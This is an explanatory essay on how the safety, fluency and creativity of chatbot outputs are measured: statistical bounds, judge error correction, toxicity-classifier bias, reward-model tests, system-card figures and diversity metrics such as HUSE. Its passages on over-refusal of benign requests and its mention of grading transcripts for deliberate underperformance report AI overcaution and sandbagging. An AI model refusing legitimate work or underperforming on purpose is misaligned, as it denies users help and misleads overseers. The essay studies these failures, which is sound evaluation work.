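Suppose a method gave no harmful answers to 300 prompts, the number in AdaSearch's main experiments, and every label was correct. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1%. At that rate, a chatbot would give about 10,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

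When a test finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on the harm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. Pant's 50 harmful prompts could at best have given a bound of about 6%. Researchers would need about 30,000 answers, none of them harmful, to lower the bound to one in 10,000. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

### How a judge's errors distort the result

Automatic judges make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that a judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity sounds accurate. This is what it would report for two systems that each give 10,000 answers:

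| | True harm 2% | True harm 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 490 | 495 |
| Reported harm | 6.70% | 5.85% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 73% | 85% |

The second system is half as harmful as the first, but its reported harm is only about 13% lower. Most of the reported harm consists of the judge's false alarms, which barely change when real harm falls.

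If the error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first system, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017/0.85, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

The judge's error rates have to be estimated from human labels, and when harm is rare, small errors in those estimates can greatly change the corrected rate. If the judge's specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same reported 6.7% would correspond to a true rate of 0.8%. Estimating a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 answers that people have labelled harmless. Estimating sensitivity requires harmful answers, and if 2% of answers are harmful, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100. The labels are also imperfect,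 since human raters often disagree about what is harmful.

A judge's error rates can also differ between systems, and over-refusal could then look like an improvement in safety. Suppose the judge never flags a stock refusal, and a method replaces half of the 9,800 harmless answers with needless refusals but leaves the 200 harmful ones unchanged. False alarms fall from 490 to 245, which lowers reported harm by more than a third, from 6.7% to 4.25%.

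### Toxicity scores and human raters in 2021

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen to an automatic score after researchers have reduced harm. The DeepMind team used Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. They tried to detoxify a 1.4-billion-parameter language model by removing toxic documents from its training data, filtering its outputs, and steering its internal state during generation.

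Using all three techniques together reduced how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scored above 0.5 for toxicity. The rate fell from 44% to 1% for non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% for toxic prompts.

Then 49 annotators rated samples of the output, with at least three people rating each text. Average human toxicity ratings also fell, and methods with lower automatic averages generally had lower human ones, so the classifier ranked whole systems well. But its high scores for single texts became less reliable as the methods got stronger. Among texts it scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification most of the texts it scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms. The drop in real toxicity would produce this pattern even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, just as the share of wrong flags rises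 from 73% to 85% in the example above.

The false alarms followed a pattern. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the automatic score further might therefore have removed mentions of gay people instead of toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues found damage of this kind in the models themselves. The original model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well. Filtering the training data worsened predictions for both, but more for women. Predictions also worsened more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) attributes such effects to toxicity datasets, in which the toxic label often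 coincides with African-American English and mentions of minorities, so detoxification methods steer models away from both.

Human raters also didn't find the difference between dialects that automatic scores showed. Given tweets as prompts, the filtered model produced at least one continuation with a high automatic toxicity score for 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Average human toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. This gives reason to doubt a large gap but doesn't rule one out, because the raters saw only 100 texts per group and judged single continuations instead of the worst of 25.

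Perplexity would have been a poor measure of these side effects, for the same reason that a model can mostly write gibberish and still have good held-out perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters. By their formula, a filter that blocked nine out of ten texts about women would raise the perplexity of a 100-token text about women by at most 2.3%. A large rise in perplexity for one group is good evidence of harm to that group, but a small rise doesn't show that the group is unaffected.

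Even a large rise in perplexity needs interpretation. The strictest training filter raised perplexity by about 19% on the least toxic held-out documents and by about 150% on the most toxic ones. The larger rise is arguably what the filter was meant to produce, because it means the model assigns lower probability to toxic text. Annotators saw little difference in how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent the outputs were.

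### A current judge checked against a person

Chatbot judges have largely replaced toxicity classifiers, and they can follow a detailed definition of harm. Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade each answer from 1 to 5, and counted grades of 3 or more as harmful. A graduate student graded 400 of the answers on the same scale, without knowing which model had produced each one. The student and GPT-4o agreed on whether an answer was harmful in 86.0% of cases.

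The paper also reports a kappa of 0.738 for this comparison. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The reported value can't be right for the same labels, because kappa can't exceed about 0.725 with two categories and 86% agreement. GPT-4o counted 78% of the sample as harmful, which would put kappa between 0.47 and 0.67. The researchers may have calculated the reported value from the five-point grades, or made a mistake. Agreement of 86% is still far better than chance, but somewhat less impressive than a kappa of 0.738 suggests.

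The agreement figure also isn't enough to correct a harm rate, because it doesn't separate false alarms from misses. GPT-4o and the student disagreed on 56 answers. If all 56 were false alarms, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 39% of the answers that the student considered harmless. If all were misses, it flagged none of the harmless answers but missed 15% of the harmful ones. For a system with a true harm rate of 2%, the first set of error rates would produce a measured rate of about 40%, and the second would produce 1.7%. The actual error rates are probably between these extremes, but researchers need the breakdown to apply the correction formula. They would also need evidence from much safer systems, since most of the answers in this sample were harmful.

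To see whether agreement varied by model, the researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on about 50 answers from each model. The table also gives the share of answers GPT-4o rated harmful after the model had fetched the page, at the usual cut-off and a stricter one.

| Model | GPT-4o and Claude agree | Harmful at grade 3 or more | Harmful at grade 4 or more |
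|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 98.0% | 86.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.2% | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 94.5% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 92.7% | 68.7% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.4% | 51.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 60.1% | 24.0% |

The judges agreed least about the two Llama models, which gave many borderline answers. The stricter cut-off reduces the Llama models' harm rates by more than half, but most of the other models' by only 10% to 15%. Granite goes from 9 points worse than Llama-3.1-8B to 35 points worse. The cut-off doesn't change the ranking of the seven models, but it matters to a reader who wants to know how much safer one model is than another.

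A model's harm rate also depends on which answers the researchers count. Mistral-7B's rate of 100% comes from only 23 answers, because it rarely fetched the page. Counting only harmful answers that followed a fetch, as a share of all requests, gives it the lowest rate of the seven models, 7.8%. But when it didn't fetch the page, it often gave a harmful answer based on its training. Including those answers raises its rate to 67.2%, the third highest.

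### Which harms reward models recognise

Reward models can be tested in the same way, by checking whether they score a safe answer above an unsafe one. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026; first released in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*) tested 27 models and studied five highly rated ones in depth. On 1,183 pairs of synthetic answers, the five scored the safe answer higher 84% to 92% of the time, which is good evidence that reward scores carry information about safety.

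Scores on the original RewardBench, a standard benchmark, also predicted accuracy on the safety pairs fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67 across 24 models. But accuracy varied with the type of harm. Four of the five models did worst on discrimination, where their accuracy ranged from 76% to 86%.

For social bias, the average was misleading because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave the reward models short contexts, each with a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. An older relative of the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation in 49% of pairs overall, which looks neutral, but the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the reverse.

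A second test of gender bias changed only the pronouns in a sentence and recorded which version scored higher. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between them, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models in the first test. The tests measure different things, since a model can score "he" and "she" equally on average and still score "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses.

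Avoiding stereotypes doesn't always mean that a reward model scores text sensibly. InternLM2-7B avoided them most, but in 56% of pairs it scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical one that fitted the context. If it were used for best-of-n sampling, it could select irrelevant answers over relevant ones, although the study didn't test this. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reversed the result, and InternLM2-7B then behaved much like the other four models.

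The wording of the test mattered even more for moral judgements. On one set of everyday moral choices, the highest-scoring of the five reward models on RewardBench picked the acceptable action only 39% of the time, worse than guessing. When the prompt stated the task, it did so 99.6% of the time. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore attribute the poor results on that set to the test format.

### Safety results in system cards

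AI companies publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. The better ones report the components of safety separately. The system card for Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) gives a harmless-response rate of 98.76% on requests that violate Anthropic's policies, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. It reports refusals of benign requests separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) also distinguishes the two.

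The distinction between refusing malicious requests and refusing legitimate ones matters because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones, according to Anthropic's card for the model (June 2026). Results by topic matter too. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 (2026) describes performance on prompts related to its usage policy and user wellbeing as generally similar to that of earlier models, but mentions regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

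A policy test can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's tests for mental health and self-harm check only whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A curt refusal to someone in distress could pass. OpenAI designed its safe-completion training to make answers as helpful as safety allows, and also tested it with human raters.

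Anthropic uses models as graders for at least some of its checks. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts of Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance. A researcher then followed up on the flagged transcripts by hand. This catches the grader's false alarms, but someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged transcripts to find what it missed.

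Because the harm rates in these cards are very low, missed harmful answers are a bigger worry than false alarms. A harmless-response rate of 98.76% means that 1.24% of answers were graded harmful. If a model did the grading, its specificity must have been about 98.8% or higher, because otherwise false alarms alone would have exceeded 1.24%. But its sensitivity could be almost anything. A grader that made no false alarms but caught only half of the harmful answers would report a harm rate of 1.24% when the true rate was 2.48%.

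As harm rates approach zero, over-refusal rates may become more informative. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's card, calls the harmful-request test saturated at 99.78%. Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.23% of benign requests, but that was more than four times Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.05%.

### The case for automatic safety scoring

Even a judge with known flaws can find differences that people would struggle to find alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1% at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 2,300 correctly labeled answers from each system. With the judge in the earlier example, it needs about 12,800 from each. At a minute per answer, one person would need 77 hours to label the smaller set, whereas the judge can grade the larger one with no human reading. This works only if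 the judge makes errors at the same rate on both systems, which a modest number of human labels can help to check.

Automatic scoring also covers far more situations than human evaluation. Welbl and colleagues ran the classifier on 25 continuations for each of 100,000 prompts, or 2.5 million texts for most of their models. Their annotators read 300 texts per model. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 texts would probably be missing from the human sample but would occur about 250 times in the automatic one, where someone would still have to recognise it among the false alarms.

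Automatic judges also spare people from reading abuse and descriptions of violence. Welbl and colleagues submitted their study to an ethics committee, included wellbeing in the annotators' training and let them switch to other work. Some opted out. Repeating such a study for every small change to a model would expose many more people to the same material for little benefit.

Automatic scoring can also fail on the prompts where safety matters most. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model classify 200 prompts, and it produced no valid result for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Dropping failed items from an average would have removed some of the most sensitive cases, so evaluators should count these failures and have someone read them.

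Combining a judge with human labels can give a more precise estimate than the same number of labels alone. Suppose the judge from the earlier example flags 670 of 10,000 answers, and people label all 670 plus a random 1,000 of the rest. They would find 180 harmful answers among the flagged ones and about two among the others, so they would estimate a harm rate of between about 1.8% and 2.5% across all 10,000. Labelling 1,670 random answers instead would give a range of about 1.5% to 2.7%. With the judge, however, annotators would read about 180 harmful answers instead of about 33.

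## Creativity and diversity

A chatbot's answers can be safe and fluent and earn high reward scores without containing any original ideas. This hardly matters for help with a tax form, but it does matter for stories, jokes and slogans. If safety tuning makes a model worse at these, its reward and perplexity scores may not show it.

### Novelty with value

Researchers usually define creativity as novelty combined with value. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) draws on two well-known versions. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines a creative product as novel, surprising and valuable, while the psychologist Mark Runco requires originality and effectiveness. Other theories also consider who made the work and how. By those standards, a language model's writing may not be creative, however good it is, but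 an evaluation of outputs can only judge the finished text.

A string of random words is very surprising, but it isn't creative because it has no value. The sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is fluent and sometimes the right answer, but it isn't creative either, because it says nothing new. A model that recites a Shakespeare sonnet produces a valuable text, but not a new one.

Unlike creativity, diversity is a property of a set of texts. If a model writes a fine new sonnet about autumn and then gives the same sonnet to everyone who asks for one, each reader sees only one copy and can fairly call it creative. The model's average rating is therefore excellent, even though its answers to that request have no diversity. Conversely, a program that prints random words produces diverse outputs, but they are worthless.

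Some automatic metrics measure only one part of creativity. The Creativity Index measures novelty by searching for a text's phrases in a collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. For each length L from 5 to 12 words, it finds the share of the text's words that don't belong to any matching sequence of L or more words, then adds up the eight shares. A recited Shakespeare sonnet scores 0 if the collection contains it, and random words score close to 8, the maximum.

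### Perplexity points both ways

As a measure of creativity, perplexity has the same weakness, since random words score very high. But most model outputs are readable, and among readable texts high perplexity could be a sign of originality, depending on the texts and on who judges them.

In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) used GPT-2 models to compute the perplexity of 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They counted 618 as canonical, mainly because their authors appear on many university reading lists or in a leading anthology, or because Penguin publishes the books as classics. Another 85 were by Nobel Prize winners, and 228 had been on bestseller lists.

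Canonical novels and novels by Nobel winners had the highest perplexities. Bestsellers had below-average perplexities, as did novels with an average rating above 3.8 out of 5 on Goodreads, a website where the public reviews books. So even in a single study, the direction of the relationship between perplexity and judged quality depends on whether the judges are professors and prize committees or ordinary readers.

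Bizzoni and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise each group of novels from perplexity and other features, such as vocabulary, sentence length and emotional tone. They evaluated the classifiers by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Removing perplexity lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.68 for Nobel winners' novels and from 0.70 to 0.69 for bestsellers. The Nobel result is uncertain because scores varied by about 0.07 between runs. Literary prestige is also a rough substitute for creativity, since it depends partly on what publishers keep in print and what teachers assign.

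For short stories, Tutone and colleagues found a weak relationship in the other direction. Readers' ratings tended to fall as perplexity under Llama-3-8B rose. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.23 with ratings of how well the story achieved its aim and −0.21 with ratings of its richness of detail. Its correlations with ratings of other qualities were weaker.

Correlations like these could miss a real relationship if the best stories have moderate perplexity. Suppose five stories with perplexities of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 get ratings of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. Perplexity then predicts the ratings exactly, but the correlation is zero. Tutone and colleagues expect this pattern for another of their metrics, which measures how much a story's sentences differ in meaning. They argue that a good story should be neither repetitive nor disjointed, but they test the metric with a rank correlation, which can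 detect only a steady rise or fall. An evaluator could instead look for a range of perplexity in which good stories are common, though that range would probably differ between genres and scoring models.

### Two hundred short stories

The same study broadly tests whether automatic scores can replace readers. Tutone and colleagues took 100 human-written stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from suggested premises. Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each wrote 20 more, with instructions to use 200 to 500 words. Volunteers and an LLM judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without being told who or what had written them.

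These are the average scores on six of the dimensions. "Authenticity" means that the story seems to have a genuine, personal voice.

| Dimension | Readers, human-written | Readers, model-written | Judge, human-written | Judge, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
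| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers found the two sets nearly equal. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, where the models scored higher. With 11 comparisons, one or two weak results can easily arise by chance, so the authenticity result (p = 0.025) is weak evidence, though the elaboration result (p = 0.005) is stronger.

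The 115 raters gave 441 ratings, or about 2.2 per story. They ranged from professors to people with no academic background, and 91% were native speakers of Italian. Every story was available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated all the human-written stories, while each model translated its own. Raters who chose the Italian versions therefore read a model's wording even when a person had written the original, which may have made the human and model-written stories look more alike. The two sets also came from different premises, which could have created some of the differences between them or hidden others.

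The paper does not report how well the raters agreed with one another, and disagreement lowers the correlation between ratings and any metric. If two people's ratings of the same story correlated at 0.3, even a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate at only about 0.70 with the mean of 2.2 ratings per story. A measured correlation of 0.20 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.29.

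Noise on that scale can't explain why automatic metrics correlate so weakly with readers' ratings. Tutone and colleagues tested seven metrics, including perplexity, the Creativity Index and several measures of repetition. Most of the 77 correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated with rated creativity at 0.07 and with no other dimension above 0.11. The highest correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and elaboration, perhaps because detailed descriptions often use parallel sentences.

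The LLM judge gave every model-written story 5.00 for creativity, effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality and value. Its scores on these dimensions therefore don't distinguish good model-written stories from bad ones or show which of the five models writes best.

Tutone and colleagues call this a systematic self-preference, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories, so any such preference would have to be for machine writing in general. The evidence is stronger for novelty, where the judge put model-written stories ahead by 0.70 points and the readers by 0.15. For overall creativity, the gaps were about the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for the readers, though the judge's scores had little room to rise.

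On human-written stories, where the judge's scores varied more, their rank correlation with readers' ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Seven of the 11 correlations were statistically significant, so the judge's scores contained some information. The judge seems to have confused detail with inventiveness, since its creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores, whereas readers' creativity ratings were mainly related to novelty, originality, surprise and value.

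The study used only one judge, and Tutone and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary models often agree somewhat better with people. The judge also saw each story without its premise, although two dimensions depend on whether the story suits the premise. The results are good evidence against using this judge with these instructions, but a stronger judge that compared stories in pairs might do better, since it could not give every story full marks.

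### Reward models as literary critics

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise comparison with 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts ranged from poems and fantasy stories to product reviews. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes. Trained annotators then scored each remaining text from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and good enough to publish). The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

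The four reward models that give a single score chose the better text only 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would get 50%. LLM judges averaged 53.9%. According to the abstract, generative reward models, which write out their reasons first, achieved 81.8%, but the results in the paper itself are weaker.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Single score | 46.8% | 53.5% |
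| RM-Mistral-7B | Single score | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Single score | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% result comes from one generative reward model in one language. The other five generative results range from 50.3% to 73.3%, and the average of all six is about 65%. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also writes out its reasons but does little better than the single-score models, so reasoning alone can't explain the best result. LLM judges with built-in reasoning had no consistent advantage either.

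AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same average, which may be a copying error. If so, the average for single-score models is slightly wrong, but even replacing one of the two results with RM-Mistral's 62.6% would raise it only to 54.7%. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so its poor results on poetry are weak evidence about reward models trained on general conversation. RM-Mistral's 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs is far too high to be luck.

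Ying and colleagues emphasise how much reward models' accuracy varies between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the results are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only 11 pairs. A model with an accuracy of 18.2% would then have got two right. Random guessing would get two or fewer right about 3% of the time, and with 21 models and eight genres in two languages, a few such results are unsurprising.

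The pairs also isolate creativity less well than intended. Ying and colleagues describe the texts as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The annotators scored structure and relevance as well as originality. Even so, general reward models had great difficulty choosing between competent texts, which is a problem for any method that uses these models to improve writing.

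Training a reward model for the task helps. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from WritingPrompts and treated the one with more upvotes as better. To make the votes more informative, they kept only pairs in which the winner had substantially more upvotes and was posted later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won about half the time.

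On 2,480 newer pairs, their best reward models agreed with Reddit's users 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training the generative reward model to write out its reasons lowered its accuracy to 72%, contrary to what Ying and colleagues would predict. Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality because they also depend on humour, fashion and the author's reputation, but a reward model could evidently learn something from them.

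The advantage mostly disappeared on new stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 10 to 13 readers chose between the stories that the best reward model ranked highest and lowest. They preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked story 41%. The published version of *LitBench* (2026) gives 56.4% and 43.6%.

Readers thus disagreed with the reward model about 40% of the time, even though they were comparing its highest- and lowest-scored texts out of 64, which should be the easiest pair to judge. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste that no single score could capture. The study is also small. Even if all of the roughly 460 votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, and votes on the same pair aren't independent.

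On five other sets of texts, largely written by language models or edited from their drafts, the reward model's accuracy was between 47% and 67%, and it was close to 50% on four of them. Its 78% accuracy on Reddit stories is therefore good evidence that it can rank more Reddit stories, but only weak evidence that it can be used to steer a chatbot.

### What tuning can do to diversity

A reward model that scored every text correctly could still reduce diversity. Suppose a language model gives half its stories happy endings and half sad ones, and 60% of readers prefer the happy ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal reward model scores happy endings about 0.41 higher. If preference tuning works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of a happy ending by exp(0.41/β), where a smaller β gives the reward more weight. The share of happy endings rises to 60% when β is 1, matching the share of readers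 who prefer them, and to 98% when β is 0.1.

Best-of-30 would go further, producing a sad ending only if all 30 samples had one, about once in a billion stories. Average approval would rise from 50% to 60%, so a preference study would record an improvement even though sad endings had almost disappeared. In 2025, Jia and colleagues found this sort of conflict between users' tastes.

Diversity also falls if the reward favours text that was already probable under the original model. Suppose the reward includes, among other terms, c times the log-probability of a response under that model. Perfect tuning then raises each response's original probability to the power 1 + c/β. If three equally good answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and c/β is 2, tuning changes them to 78%, 17% and 5%.

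*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports style biases that could have this effect, but they are small on average, and some would push a model away from its usual style instead.

The amount of selection an inference-time method applies roughly indicates how much diversity it could remove. If a model has a very large number of equally likely ways to continue a text, best-of-30 reduces their effective number, as measured by entropy, by a factor of about 11. AdaSearch, which repeats the selection for every block, reduces it by a factor of about 6,000. Real models don't start with equally likely continuations, and selection can increase diversity if the original model usually gives the same bad answer.

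In AdaSearch's 2025 results, best-of-30 had slightly higher diversity than the untreated model, and the more intensive search had lower diversity. But a count of distinct word pairs can show only whether wording has become more repetitive, not how many different stories a user would get by asking for one several times. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) point out in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that a model with a single memorised answer for each prompt can score well on such counts if the answers differ between prompts.

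Safety tuning can reduce diversity more directly by replacing answers with refusals. For example, the model that Lyu and Rahmani trained in 2026 seemed to refuse about 40% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. If half of the people asking a chatbot for a murder mystery get the same refusal, then at least a quarter of all pairs of these people get identical answers. Measuring diversity only among the stories the chatbot writes would miss this loss.

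Fine-tuning often made writing more original in the 2026 experiments by Macocco and colleagues, so not all tuning makes writing more uniform. Tutone and colleagues warn that writing could become more uniform in the longer term if developers keep training models on the judgements of other models. They cite research in which language models made writing more homogeneous, and a judge model that rates machine writing above human writing could reinforce this effect.

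The most direct test of how tuning affects diversity is to ask a model for many answers to the same prompt, before and after tuning, and compare how much the answers within each set differ. The comparison also needs a measure of quality, since a tuned model can appear less diverse simply because it no longer produces incoherent text.

### Measuring quality and diversity together

Hashimoto and colleagues devised a single score for quality and diversity, called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). It is based on a game in which a coin toss decides whether a player sees a text by a person or by the model, and the player guesses which it is. If the model writes exactly as people do, even an ideal player is wrong half the time. The ideal score is twice the lowest possible error rate, so it runs from 0, when the player can always tell, to 1, when the player can only guess.

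A human rater who sees one text at a time is bad at guessing whether a model or a person wrote it, because the rater doesn't know what else the model writes. Suppose people answer a question with four equally common sentences, A, B, C and D, while the model always answers with A. Sentence A looks human, so the rater can only guess. An ideal judge who knows that the model always writes A would guess "model" for A and "person" for the other three. If half the texts come from people, this judge is wrong only when a person writes A, which is one time in eight. The score is twice the error rate, or 0.25. Quality ratings of A would not show that the model never writes B, C or D.

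Held-out perplexity has the opposite weakness. It would heavily penalise this model for giving B, C and D almost no probability, but it hardly penalises a model that writes gibberish 99% of the time. The gibberish is obvious in the guessing game, where that model scores about 0.01. Perplexity also becomes infinite if an otherwise perfect model gives a single test sentence a probability of zero.

The ideal player needs only two numbers for each text, its probability among human texts, p_human, and its probability under the model, p_model. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a person wrote it is

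p_human / (p_human + p_model)

and the best guess is "person" whenever p_human is larger. The model supplies p_model, but nobody knows p_human. Hashimoto and colleagues estimated it by asking 20 crowdworkers how typical each sentence was and averaging their answers. On Reddit comments, this average correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a sentence actually occurred.

The HUSE calculation used 100 human-written and 100 model-written sentences for each system. Each sentence became a point on a graph, with its average typicality rating on one axis and its log-probability under the model, divided by its length, on the other. Both axes were scaled to have equal spread. A simple classifier then used the 16 nearest other points to guess whether a human or the model wrote each sentence, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate.

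Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. If adding the model's probabilities makes the two kinds of sentence easier to tell apart, the researchers attribute the difference to missing diversity:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

In the example with four sentences, HUSE-Q would ideally be 1 and HUSE 0.25, so HUSE-D would be 0.25.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the effect of lowering a model's sampling temperature, which makes the model choose probable words more often. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its original probabilities.

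| Task | Temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Writing headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Replying to comments | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Replying to comments | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly raised human ratings of both systems but reduced their HUSE scores, because the loss of diversity outweighed the gain in quality. For example, at a temperature of 0.7 the headline model gave a very low probability to "NFL's Bills shake up front office", which people found perfectly typical. These were small models from 2019, and the losses came from sampling temperature, not safety tuning. But preference tuning that favours probable text changes a model's output in much the same way, so ratings of single answers could hide the same loss of diversity.

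HUSE requires about 4,000 ratings per system, and Hashimoto and colleagues found that headlines needed more than 20 ratings each for a stable result. A low score is good evidence that a model's texts differ from the human ones, but a model can score high without matching them, because HUSE's two measurements can miss differences that an ideal player would use. The experiments covered only single sentences, and typicality may be much harder to judge for a whole story.

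Matching human writing isn't always the aim. If the reference is unfiltered internet text, a model that insulted people as often as internet users do would get a better HUSE score than one that never did. Evaluators should therefore compare a safety-tuned model's outputs with a collection of acceptable answers instead. Hashimoto and colleagues allow for this, since the reference texts can come from experts.

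HUSE also requires the probability that the whole system produces each text. Developers can compute this directly for a model trained with DPO or RLHF. For AdaSearch, it depends on how a text's reward compares with the rewards of every other candidate the model might have drawn, so estimating it would take a great deal of computation. Using DeepSeek-7B's own probabilities would ignore the effect of the search. For methods like AdaSearch, sampling repeated answers to the same prompts is the more practical way to look for lost diversity.

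## What human judgement can and cannot establish

Much of the evidence against automatic scores is that they disagree with people. That counts against the scores only if the people are right, and the usual case for human evaluation takes this for granted. It has three premises:

1. Fluency and creativity are properties of how texts strike readers.
2. Suitable readers can report this reliably.
3. Nobody has shown that an automatic score can stand in for those readers on the outputs in question.

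If all three are true, researchers can only learn how fluent or creative a system's outputs are by asking people. Researchers working on safety tuning usually also need to know whether the outputs are true and harmless, which the argument doesn't cover.

### Properties that depend on readers

If all competent readers of English find a sentence natural, then it is natural, because no further fact about its fluency could prove them all wrong. A single rater can still be mistaken, by reading too quickly or not knowing the dialect. Fluency therefore depends on how natural the text seems to suitable readers who give it enough attention.

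Creativity depends only partly on readers' judgement. Readers largely determine whether a story is moving or funny, but whether it is new depends on what other people have already written, so a reader can mistake a copied sonnet for an original. Readers who see one text at a time also can't tell how much a model repeats itself across answers.

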